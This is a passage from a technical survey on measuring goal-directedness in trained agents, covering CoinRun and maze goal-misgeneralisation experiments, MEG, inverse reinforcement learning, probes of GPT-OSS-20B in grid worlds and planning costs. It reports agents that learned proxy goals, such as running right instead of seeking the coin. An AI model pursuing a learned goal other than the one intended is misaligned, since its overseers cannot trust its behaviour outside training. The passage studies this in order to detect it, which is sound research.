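Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and counted coins. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. A baseline that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and right got it in 55.50 percent. The sampling error is only about 0.2 points, so the gap is probably real. But the researchers think it plausible that the agent did better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

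Any score that depends only on the return would be misleading for an agent that has learned to move right rather than seek the coin. This agent reaches the coin 59 percent of the time, so MEG, with the coin as the utility function, gives it the same score as an agent that seeks the coin and succeeds equally often. That score will be well above zero if random actions rarely reach the coin. Comparing the agent with a policy that always moves right reveals the mistake, but an analyst has to suspect this behavior before choosing that comparison.

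The reward function stayed the same in these experiments, but small changes to the levels changed what the agents learned. Putting the coin in a random place in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on mazes with cheese always in the top right corner, and the agents went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Spreading the cheese over a larger region around the corner helped, but the mazes needed more variety than the coin levels, and the agents kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

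The learned goal doesn't have to match the reward perfectly even in training. In another game, agents collected keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest they opened. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

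### Goals that tie in training

On the training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the right end" predict the same moves, so they save the same number of bits. An estimator that uses only those levels can separate the two goals only by the length of their descriptions, which is the same if its language has one word for each.

Assuming the wrong goal can greatly increase the number of bits needed to encode a maze agent's moves. Suppose an agent in the 64-cell maze has learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese always was. The analyst moves the cheese, and the agent takes ten moves to the corner, six of which lead away from the cheese. With an error rate of 0.05, encoding the ten moves takes 0.7 bits if the assumed goal is the top right corner and about 36 bits if it is the cheese. Uniform guessing takes 20 bits. Before the cheese moved, the code length would have been 0.7 bits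 under either goal.

A length penalty can choose correctly between goals that fit the agent's behavior equally well only if the goals that are short in the analyst's language are also simple for the network. Langosco and colleagues expect networks to learn goals that rely on simpler features or that pay off more often than the intended one. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time, excluding runs in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. The words "yellow" and "line" are about equally short, so their length doesn't predict that preference.

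Estimators can identify different goals in the same agent, depending on which part they examine. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. In CoinRun the critic gave its highest values to the end of the level, whether or not the coin was there. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the agent reached the wall, but the actor went straight through the wall all 114 times. An estimator based on behaviour would identify the goal as "move right", and one based on the critic would identify it as "reach the wall", so neither would identify the coin as the goal.

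### Five checks

A score that measures goal-directedness should pass these checks:

- Policies without a goal score low. These include random moves, reactive rules such as following a wall, and trained policies that the analyst has scrambled. Scrambled policies are a demanding test because they keep many of the original's habits.
- The score rises with training. It should do so for the goal the agent is actually learning, which may not be the intended one at every stage. The score for the cheese should stay low while an agent is still heading for the corner.
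- The known goal scores higher than its rivals, and the rivals include plausible substitutes such as the right end of the level.
- The goal goes on predicting the agent's moves after the analyst changes the environment.
- The score detects more than the training method. One control would be an agent trained in the same way and for just as long, but with rewards that arrive at random whatever it does.

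The table compares the three estimators that come closest to scoring goal-directedness directly: the agent and device mixtures, MEG, and the reward-counting classifier of Xu and Rivera.

| Check | Agent and device mixtures | MEG | Reward-counting classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policies without a goal score low | Yes, on hand-made paths | Yes for nearly random moves; no test on the rest | No: scrambled taxi policies scored like the originals |
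| Score rises with training | No test | No test, though it rises as errors become rarer | No: trained taxi agents fell on the wrong side |
| Known goal beats its rivals | Yes, on hand-made paths | No: in CliffWorld a fitted utility beat the true reward | Impossible, because it names no goal |
| Goal predicts in a changed environment | No test | No test | Partly: it ranked language models tuned on a second set of maths problems |
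| Detects more than the training method | No test | No test | Doubtful |

The agent and device mixtures have passed tests only on scripted behaviour. One of these tests is by Langosco and colleagues, who use the mixtures to define goal misgeneralisation. By their definition, a policy misgeneralises if it earns little reward in the new environment while its paths are more probable under the agent mixture than under the device mixture. They tested this in a 20-by-20 gridworld where any accessible square could be the goal, using paths generated by rules that imitate their trained networks.

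| Path | Agent | Device | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the fixed goal, as in training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the old spot after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| To the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The first two paths both take the shortest route from a random start to one fixed square. Only the position of the intended goal differs, so the mixtures are right to call both of them agents. The third verdict is less informative than it looks, because uniform guessing over 50 random moves takes 69.3 nats and the device description was hardly better than that. The published results give only the probability of an agent, not the weight of each candidate square, so they don't show whether the method would have identified the right square.

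The check on changed environments is a particular problem for MEG. MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if they act differently at the start and so spend their time in different places. For example, suppose two agents start ten moves from the exit of the 64-cell maze, in episodes of ten moves. One makes the best move in every cell. The other does the same except in the starting cell, where it keeps pushing against a wall. When the objective is reaching the exit, the first scores 20 bits and the second essentially zero, though their policies match in 62 of 63 cells.

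An analyst who can query the policy in every cell gets a steadier answer. The second agent's table takes 6 bits for the goal, 6 to name the exceptional cell and 2 for the move made there, for a total of 14 bits instead of 126. The gain is 112 bits, compared with 120 for the first agent. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that observing how behaviour changes under interventions could separate true goals from spurious ones that happen to fit in one setting, but they leave this to future work.

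Xu and Rivera worried that their classifiers might learn quirks of the training process and so measure how much training a policy had received. To prevent this, they ran a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves, on top of the trained policies for half of their examples. They still report some negative evidence from earlier experiments. Their test on fine-tuned Llama models was more successful, but it can't settle whether the classifier was only detecting the training method, because it had to predict the sparsity of the training loss, which is itself a fact about that method.

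### Language models in grid worlds

With a language model, the experimenter can state the objective in the instructions. Arghal and colleagues evaluated GPT-OSS-20B using both its behaviour and readings of its internal states. In the navigation experiments, which were part of this evaluation, the model picked up useless keys.

The researchers instructed the model to reach a goal square in as few steps as possible. It saw the whole grid as text and chose one move at a time. They used five grid sizes from 7-by-7 to 15-by-15 and six wall densities, from open rooms to mazes without loops. They generated ten grids for each combination and ran the model ten times on each, stopping a run when it reached 1.5 times the length of the shortest path. An earlier attempt with partly hidden grids failed. The model ran into walls, and both it and GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, backtracked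 needlessly and headed for known dead ends.

The tests measured how often the model reached the goal, how often each move was one of the best available, how random its choices were, and how far its distribution of moves was from an optimal policy's. These measures of success and optimality are not code lengths, and they do not show how well a rival explanation would have predicted the same moves.

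The model made fewer optimal moves as grids became larger and more crowded. Arghal and colleagues also reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference on any measure over 300 pairs of grids. A goal-directed agent should pass this test, but so would an agent that moves at random.

When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the door was removed but the key remained, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs. In the grid with two equally short routes, the model succeeded in 71.4 percent of runs with a key on one route and 75.5 percent without it. Arghal and colleagues attribute the drop to the key, but with about 100 runs per condition, a difference of four runs could easily be due to chance.

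In the mazes without loops, where each cell has one best move, 66.6 percent of moves were optimal. If the errors were spread evenly over the other three moves, knowing the goal would save roughly 0.55 bits per move compared with uniform guessing. Specifying one of 225 squares as the goal takes 7.8 bits, so the total savings would exceed this after about 15 moves.

### Reading the goal from inside the model

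A move that is wrong on the real grid may be the best one on the model's inaccurate internal map. To test this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the type of each cell from the model's internal activity just before it began to reason. The best probe got about 70 percent of cells right. It usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions but recovered the walls poorly. The researchers then worked out the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves.

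| Grids | Optimal in the true grid | Optimal on the decoded map | Wrong moves that fit the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
| Size 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| Size 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| Size 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| Size 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |
| Wall density 0 | 100.0 | 94.6 | no wrong moves |
| Wall density 0.2 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 88.4 |
| Wall density 0.4 | 88.9 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
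| Wall density 0.6 | 87.3 | 80.3 | 49.6 |
| Wall density 0.8 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 47.8 |
| Wall density 1 | 66.6 | 65.8 | 37.4 |

On average, 57.9 percent of the wrong moves were optimal on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the model's failures comes from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness. That is plausible, but if the decoded goal is in the wrong place, some wrong moves will look optimal by chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead closer to any given square, so a goal placed at random would make about half of all moves look optimal.

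The true grid also predicted the model's moves better overall, accounting for about 87 percent of them, compared with 82.5 percent for the decoded maps. Between 61 and 87 percent of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the true grid, depending on the size. The maps therefore probably miss information that the model used. An estimator would usually get a shorter code from the stated goal and the true grid than from the probe's output.

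Arghal and colleagues obtained higher accuracy by allowing up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal. If a move counts as optimal whenever it suits any of the candidates, accuracy has to rise as the list grows. Choosing one of ten candidates at every step would take 3.3 bits, more than the 2 bits needed to specify the move itself, so such an explanation can fit nearly every move without compressing the agent's behavior.

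Another decoder predicted the model's next ten moves from its activity. It got the next move right 41.5 percent of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5 percent afterwards. It predicted longer plans better before reasoning, when it got all of the first five moves right in 7.3 percent of runs. Random guessing would do so in 0.1 percent, but this is a weak baseline because an agent crossing a grid often repeats its last move.

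Reading information from a network doesn't prove that the network acts on it. The researchers replaced the activity in single layers with activity from a run in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. The model's move never changed in 456 attempts, but it always changed when they replaced all layers at once. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects that it is also hard to define where a goal begins and ends using a model's internals. The probe has this problem because it finds the location of the goal square, which a model could represent while heading for the key.

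### Recovering the reward of a trained agent

Inverse reinforcement learning offers a more direct test. An experimenter trains an agent on a known reward, infers a reward from its behaviour and compares the two. A reward distance such as STARC ignores differences in scale and shaping. Other differences can matter even if the agent's behaviour has never revealed them. For example, a reward for reaching the coin and a reward for reaching the right end of the level lead to the same behaviour while the coin is at the right end, but not once someone moves it.

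Because of goal misgeneralisation, matching the training reward doesn't show that an estimator is correct. If a CoinRun agent has learned to reach the right end of the level instead of getting the coin, an estimator that returns "get the coin" matches the training reward but is wrong about the agent. The analyst has to check the recovered reward against the agent's moves in levels where the candidate rewards favour different moves.

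Most comparisons in the literature test something else. Ramachandran and Amir compared methods only on random environments with up to 1,000 states. Sapora and colleagues judged their reward programs by training new agents on them, which shows whether a program is good for training but not whether the original expert followed it.

Armstrong and colleagues used their company's algorithm to recover candidate rewards for CoinRun from images. The algorithm started with training images labelled by whether they had earned a reward. It then received unlabelled images from 50 levels with moved coins and produced two candidates, corresponding to getting the coin and reaching the right end. A person could choose between them, which takes one bit. After more training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels, compared with 65.42 percent for an agent trained on the average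 of the two candidates.

The algorithm is proprietary and the company tested it on a single game, so the result is hard to check. The candidates describe what the designers might have meant by the reward, but an estimator of goal-directedness has to identify which one the original agent was following.

None of these tests on neural networks explicitly penalized the length of the reward. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, and Velez-Ginorio and colleagues, did, but in work on gridworld demonstrations and drawings of paths.

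The maze agents of Langosco and colleagues would suit such a test because the candidate goals are few and have short descriptions. As the region where the cheese was placed during training grew, the agents shifted from going to the corner to going to the cheese. An estimator with a length penalty should switch from the corner goal to the cheese goal at about the same region size when applied to each agent's moves in mazes with the cheese placed at random.

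## Computing cost in large environments

To score a goal, an estimator has to predict what an agent with that goal would do, which means solving a planning problem for every goal. In the 64-cell maze this takes no noticeable time. In a large environment, planning time limits how many goals the estimator can score and how well it can plan for each one, and both limits affect the score.

### One planning problem for each candidate

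Value iteration is the standard exact planning method. It gives every state a value of zero, then sweeps through the states repeatedly. For each state, it adds each action's immediate reward to the discounted value of the next state and keeps the largest total as the state's new value. With S states and A actions, a sweep takes S × A lookups if each action has only one possible outcome. If an action can lead to any state, the method has to average over all S states for each action, so a sweep takes S² × A lookups.

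A sweep of the maze takes 64 × 4 = 256 lookups. The goal's value spreads one cell further with each sweep, and the farthest cell can be 63 moves away, so planning for one goal takes at most 63 sweeps, or about 16,000 lookups. The total depends on how many goals the analyst's language can express.

| Candidate goals | Number | Lookups |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one particular cell | 64 | 1 million |
| Reach any of three particular cells | 41,664 | 670 million |
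| Reach any cell in a set, with each cell marked as rewarded or not | 2^64 | 3 × 10^23 |

At a billion lookups per second, the single cells take a thousandth of a second, the triples less than a second, and the sets more than nine million years.

A length penalty can rule out most of the sets without any planning. For the agent that made 38 good moves out of 40, the message based on its best single-cell goal took 20.6 bits, so a goal that takes more than 20.6 bits to name can't give a shorter message, even if it predicts every move perfectly. Naming a set of five to 59 cells takes at least 22.9 bits, even if the receiver already knows its size. That leaves about 1.36 million smaller and larger sets, and planning for all of them takes about 22 seconds.

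Ruling out goals by their description length saves computation only if some short goal explains the record well. For an agent that moves at random, the best message is about as long as the 80 bits needed under uniform guessing. Any set of cells can be named in 64 bits, one for each cell, so no goal is long enough to rule out and the analyst would have to try them all. When the comparison is with a fixed goal-free model, one good candidate is enough to show that a goal explains the behaviour, but showing that no goal does requires the whole search.

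Fitting the model's settings can multiply the computation again. An epsilon-greedy model needs only one plan per goal, because the best moves don't depend on the error rate. Ramachandran and Amir's softmax also needs only one, because its Q-values don't depend on β. MEG's soft Q-values do depend on β, so every adjustment requires a new plan. A hundred adjustments for each of the 64 single-cell goals would take about 100 million lookups.

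Exact planning soon becomes impossible as environments grow. Adding five crates that could each be in any cell would give the maze 64^6, or about 69 billion, states. Planning is harder still when the agent sees its environment through images. A 64-by-64 picture in 256 shades of grey can take 256^4096 forms, a number with nearly 10,000 digits. Few of them ever occur, but an analyst who has only the pictures can't list the ones that do.

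The usual substitute for planning is to train a neural network on each candidate reward. The CoinRun agents trained for 200 million steps on one reward, so 64 candidates would take 12.8 billion steps, and each network would only approximate the best policy. Even for Taxi, which has 500 states, Xu and Rivera ran a million training episodes to get policies for 100 rewards.

### Trying fewer goals

The simplest way to save time is to list a few goals in advance. Orseau and colleagues solved four planning problems, one for each balloon. After that, scoring a path takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of moves, or 400 steps for 100 moves. The version that lets the agent change goals takes 50 times as long because it also tries 50 error rates, but the time is still trivial. The analysis leaves out any goal that isn't on the list.

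A short list still requires a planner that can handle the environment. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) includes several test environments with too many states to enumerate. Its comparison with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning used 250,000 value-iteration updates on randomly sampled states. In the maze with five crates, these would reach at most one state in 275,000.

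A second version sampled only states that appeared in the test recordings. This focuses planning on the relevant states, but it makes the planner's results depend on the recorded behavior. Suppose an agent takes a roundabout route through an open room, only the goal gives a reward, and all states start with a value of zero. If the planner updates only the cells on that route, all other cells stay at zero, so shortcuts through them look worthless and the roundabout route looks best.

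Language models can propose goals that were not listed in advance. Sapora and colleagues needed about 2,000 language model calls to find a reward program for each task in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. They scored each program by how well it separated the expert's states from others, which requires no planning. In their most realistic environment, a simulated Android phone, the model wrote rewards for three tasks in the clock app, using 8 to 12 demonstrations per task. The programs read a structured description of the screen, not its pixels.

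The method did worse on the simulated humanoid, the task with the most complicated body. Agents trained on the generated rewards earned about 5,800 to 5,900, compared with 6,455 for agents trained on the true reward. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model handles long lists of numbers poorly, and they list images as a limitation. In MuJoCo they also trained agents on the intermediate rewards, up to ten times per task, to collect new examples. The method therefore still needed some planning, though not for each candidate.

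To build an estimator, the analyst would also have to plan for the best few programs and compute the code length of the expert's moves under each, because a program can separate the expert's states perfectly and still predict the expert's moves badly. Planning for only those few reduces thousands of planning problems to a handful, but the search will probably miss goals unlike anything in the language model's training data.

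### Following a gradient

If the reward is a network or a table of adjustable numbers, an analyst can start with any reward and repeatedly adjust it to better fit the agent's actions. Each adjustment normally requires computing a new plan for the new reward. MEG's search for an unknown utility function requires this repeated planning, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the search may well be intractable in high-dimensional settings.

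In the largest example, *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), researchers at Google modeled drivers' route choices by inferring a reward from about 110 million training routes. The road network had 200 million states, each a stretch of road. The reward had 360 million parameters, and training took 1.4 GPU-years on a large cluster. The best route under this reward matched the driver's route exactly on 49.6 percent of trips, compared with 42.8 percent for a hand-tuned baseline.

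They trained a separate model for each region. They also merged stretches of road with only one way to continue and split busy junctions into simpler ones, which made training 2.7 times as fast with almost no change in accuracy. When planning, they considered all possible continuations for only the next H steps and assumed the single best route after that, because finding one best route is faster than weighing all the alternatives.

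At H = 10, training was 70 percent faster than with full softmax planning, and accuracy was the highest. The researchers suggest that drivers also consider alternatives only for a limited distance ahead. The evidence for this is thin, because the best models got 50.3 percent of routes in the test cities right with the mixed planner and 50.1 percent with the full one. The researchers counted differences as significant at p < 0.122, a looser threshold than the usual 0.05.

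The researchers knew the destination of every trip, so they had to infer only how drivers weigh time, distance and road type. An estimator that didn't know the destination would have 200 million to choose from, each with its own planning problem, and specifying one would take 28 bits. It would also have to encode the reward, whose 360 million parameters would add 3.3 bits per training route even at one bit each.

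Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning avoids planning from scratch after every adjustment by training the reward and a new agent together. A discriminator learns to tell the recorded behaviour from the new agent's, while the new agent learns to fool it. In the common form that Sapora and colleagues also use, the discriminator's output is

D = exp(r) / (exp(r) + π(a | s)),

where r is the inferred reward and π(a | s) is the probability that the new agent takes action a in state s.

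If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can't tell the two apart, and its best output is always 1/2. Then exp(r) = π(a | s), so the reward for each move is the logarithm of its probability. If r can depend on the action, it becomes a policy-copying reward. Sapora and colleagues let r depend only on the state, which rules out an exact copy in most environments.

They also ran the adversarial methods as baselines on tasks up to the humanoid. With 200 recorded runs, the adversarial agent earned 6,512 on the humanoid, about as much as the agent trained on the true reward. On a four-legged robot it earned 4,308, compared with 6,239 for the agent trained on the true reward. A related method that judged BabyAI mazes from images had 2,000 expert runs per task but succeeded on only 31 percent of attempts in a test that combined tasks. None of these figures measures how well the reward predicts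 the original agent's moves.

### Planning for many goals at once

Planning done for one goal can be reused for other goals in the same environment. In the maze, solving 64 planning problems gives the distance between every pair of cells. An agent whose goal is to reach any one of three cells heads for the nearest, so the same distances give the best moves for all 41,664 triples without further planning. If moves sometimes slip, this method is only approximate, because a slip can make a different cell the best target.

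In larger environments, a goal-conditioned policy can replace the table of distances. This network takes the goal as an extra input and learns to pursue many goals in one training run. It saves time but requires a larger policy, because a table of actions for every combination of state and goal has S²A entries instead of SA, or 16,384 instead of 256 in the maze. For this reason, the Google Maps researchers learned a reward, which needs only SA entries even with many destinations, and left the route-finding to a fast search algorithm.

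Sapora and colleagues tested shared training on BabyAI, where the reward depends on a written instruction as well as the state. When they combined the tasks, an agent trained on the true rewards succeeded 95 percent of the time, and one trained on a single generated reward program succeeded 92 percent of the time. Shared training therefore works at that scale, but they didn't use the agent to infer what another agent was trying to do. That would require the network to be about equally good at every candidate goal. If it is worse at the goals it practised least, the estimator will undervalue them.

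### Working backwards from values

It is much cheaper to compute a reward from its values than to compute the values from the reward. The original Bayesian method proposes a reward, plans for it and decides whether to keep it, possibly thousands of times. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose Q-values instead and work out the reward that would produce them:

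R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum runs over the next actions a′. For the maze this takes 256 lookups, the same as one sweep. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces via Function Approximation*, had already avoided repeated planning by using a function that satisfies the same equation automatically.

*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the idea to a neural network that outputs a probability distribution over Q-values. The paper's tests include a simulated lunar lander, a highway driving simulator and two Atari games, and it describes the method as the first Bayesian one to learn from raw pixels. To make this work, the method approximates the maximum of several uncertain values with a bell curve and, in continuous environments, usually estimates the average over next states from just one next state.

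The network's training objective is almost a code length. It adds the negative log probability of the agent's moves to the divergence between the inferred distribution over rewards and the prior. In a proper variational code, the first term is an average of logarithms, and the sum can't be less than the negative log evidence. This method instead averages the probabilities and then takes the logarithm, which can only lower the total. To get a valid message length, an analyst would have to recompute the first term as an average of logarithms.

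Searching through Q-values suits a prior that favours small rewards, but not one that favours goals with short descriptions. The Q-values for "reach this cell" must satisfy the Bellman equation exactly for every move in the maze. Changing them at random almost always produces a reward function with a different irregular number for each move, which takes thousands of bits to write down. An estimator that scores goals by description length therefore still has to plan for each goal.

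*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) avoids the planning problem by using preferences between demonstrations, which makes Bayesian inference possible for visual control tasks. The method helps little in measuring an unfamiliar agent, because someone would have to know which of two recordings the agent itself would prefer.

### How the search changes the score

The estimated gain is too small if the search misses the best reward or the planner stops too early. Suppose an agent in the maze makes 30 moves with a 5 percent error rate, 20 of them in cells more than ten moves from its goal. With a complete plan, the gain is about 43 bits after subtracting the 6 bits needed to name the goal. If the planner stops after ten sweeps, all four moves look equally good in the distant cells, and the gain falls to about 10 bits.

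A low score can therefore mean that no goal explains the behaviour or that the search failed to find the one that does. An analyst can test the search by training another agent in the same environment on a reward from the candidate family, checking that it pursues that reward, and scoring it the same way. If it also gets a low score, the original score is weak evidence that no goal explains the behaviour. A quicker check is to double the computing time and see whether the score rises. If it does, the original score had not settled.

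A weak planner doesn't always lower the score, because an agent that plans badly may be easier to predict with a planner that is bad in the same way. When the planner is a trained network, this can produce a false positive. Suppose an analyst tests whether a CoinRun agent seeks the coin by training a network to get the coin on levels where it is always at the right end. Like the agent, the network will probably learn to run to the right end. It will then predict the agent's moves very well on levels with the coin elsewhere, and the analyst will conclude that the agent seeks the coin.

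A weak goal-free model also raises the score. But the two sides of the comparison don't become harder to compute at the same rate as the environment grows, because a network that imitates the agent needs only its recorded moves and no planning. If an analyst spends equal computing time on both sides in a large environment, the imitator will usually come closer to its best possible performance than the reward search does, and the goal will look worse than it should. If the analyst compares the goal with uniform guessing instead, it will look better than it should.

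### What access each method needs

| Method | Needed besides the agent's recorded moves |
|---|---|
| Exact planning for a list of goals | The transition probabilities |
| Gradient search with repeated planning | The transition probabilities, or a way to run policies |
| Goal-conditioned policy | A way to run policies |
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | A way to run policies |
| Working backwards from Q-values | Nothing, but the result is cruder |
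| Reward programs from a language model | Recordings of other behaviour, and a way to run policies to compute a code length |
| Goal-free imitator | Nothing |

The backwards methods can work with different kinds of information about the environment. Bajgar and colleagues compute the average over next states exactly if they know the transition probabilities, and estimate it by sampling if they have a simulator. If they have only recordings, they use the one next state that the agent reached.

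Goal-directedness is hard to measure from recordings alone, because they don't show what would have followed the moves the agent didn't make. An analyst could give a Q-value of 0 to every move the agent made and −100 to every other move. The equation would then give each recorded move a reward of 0, which is the most probable value under a prior that peaks at zero, and a softmax model with β = 1 would predict the agent's moves almost perfectly. Even an agent that follows a table filled in by coin tosses would seem to save 2 bits per move.

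The −100s create a reward that copies the policy, but they add no penalty if the prior covers only the recorded moves. A network that shares its parameters across states can't set each value so freely, but the total still omits the penalty for copying. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* recommends adding runs by other policies, mainly to measure uncertainty in states that the expert never visited. An estimator of goal-directedness also needs such runs, so that the penalty applies to the moves that the agent rejected.
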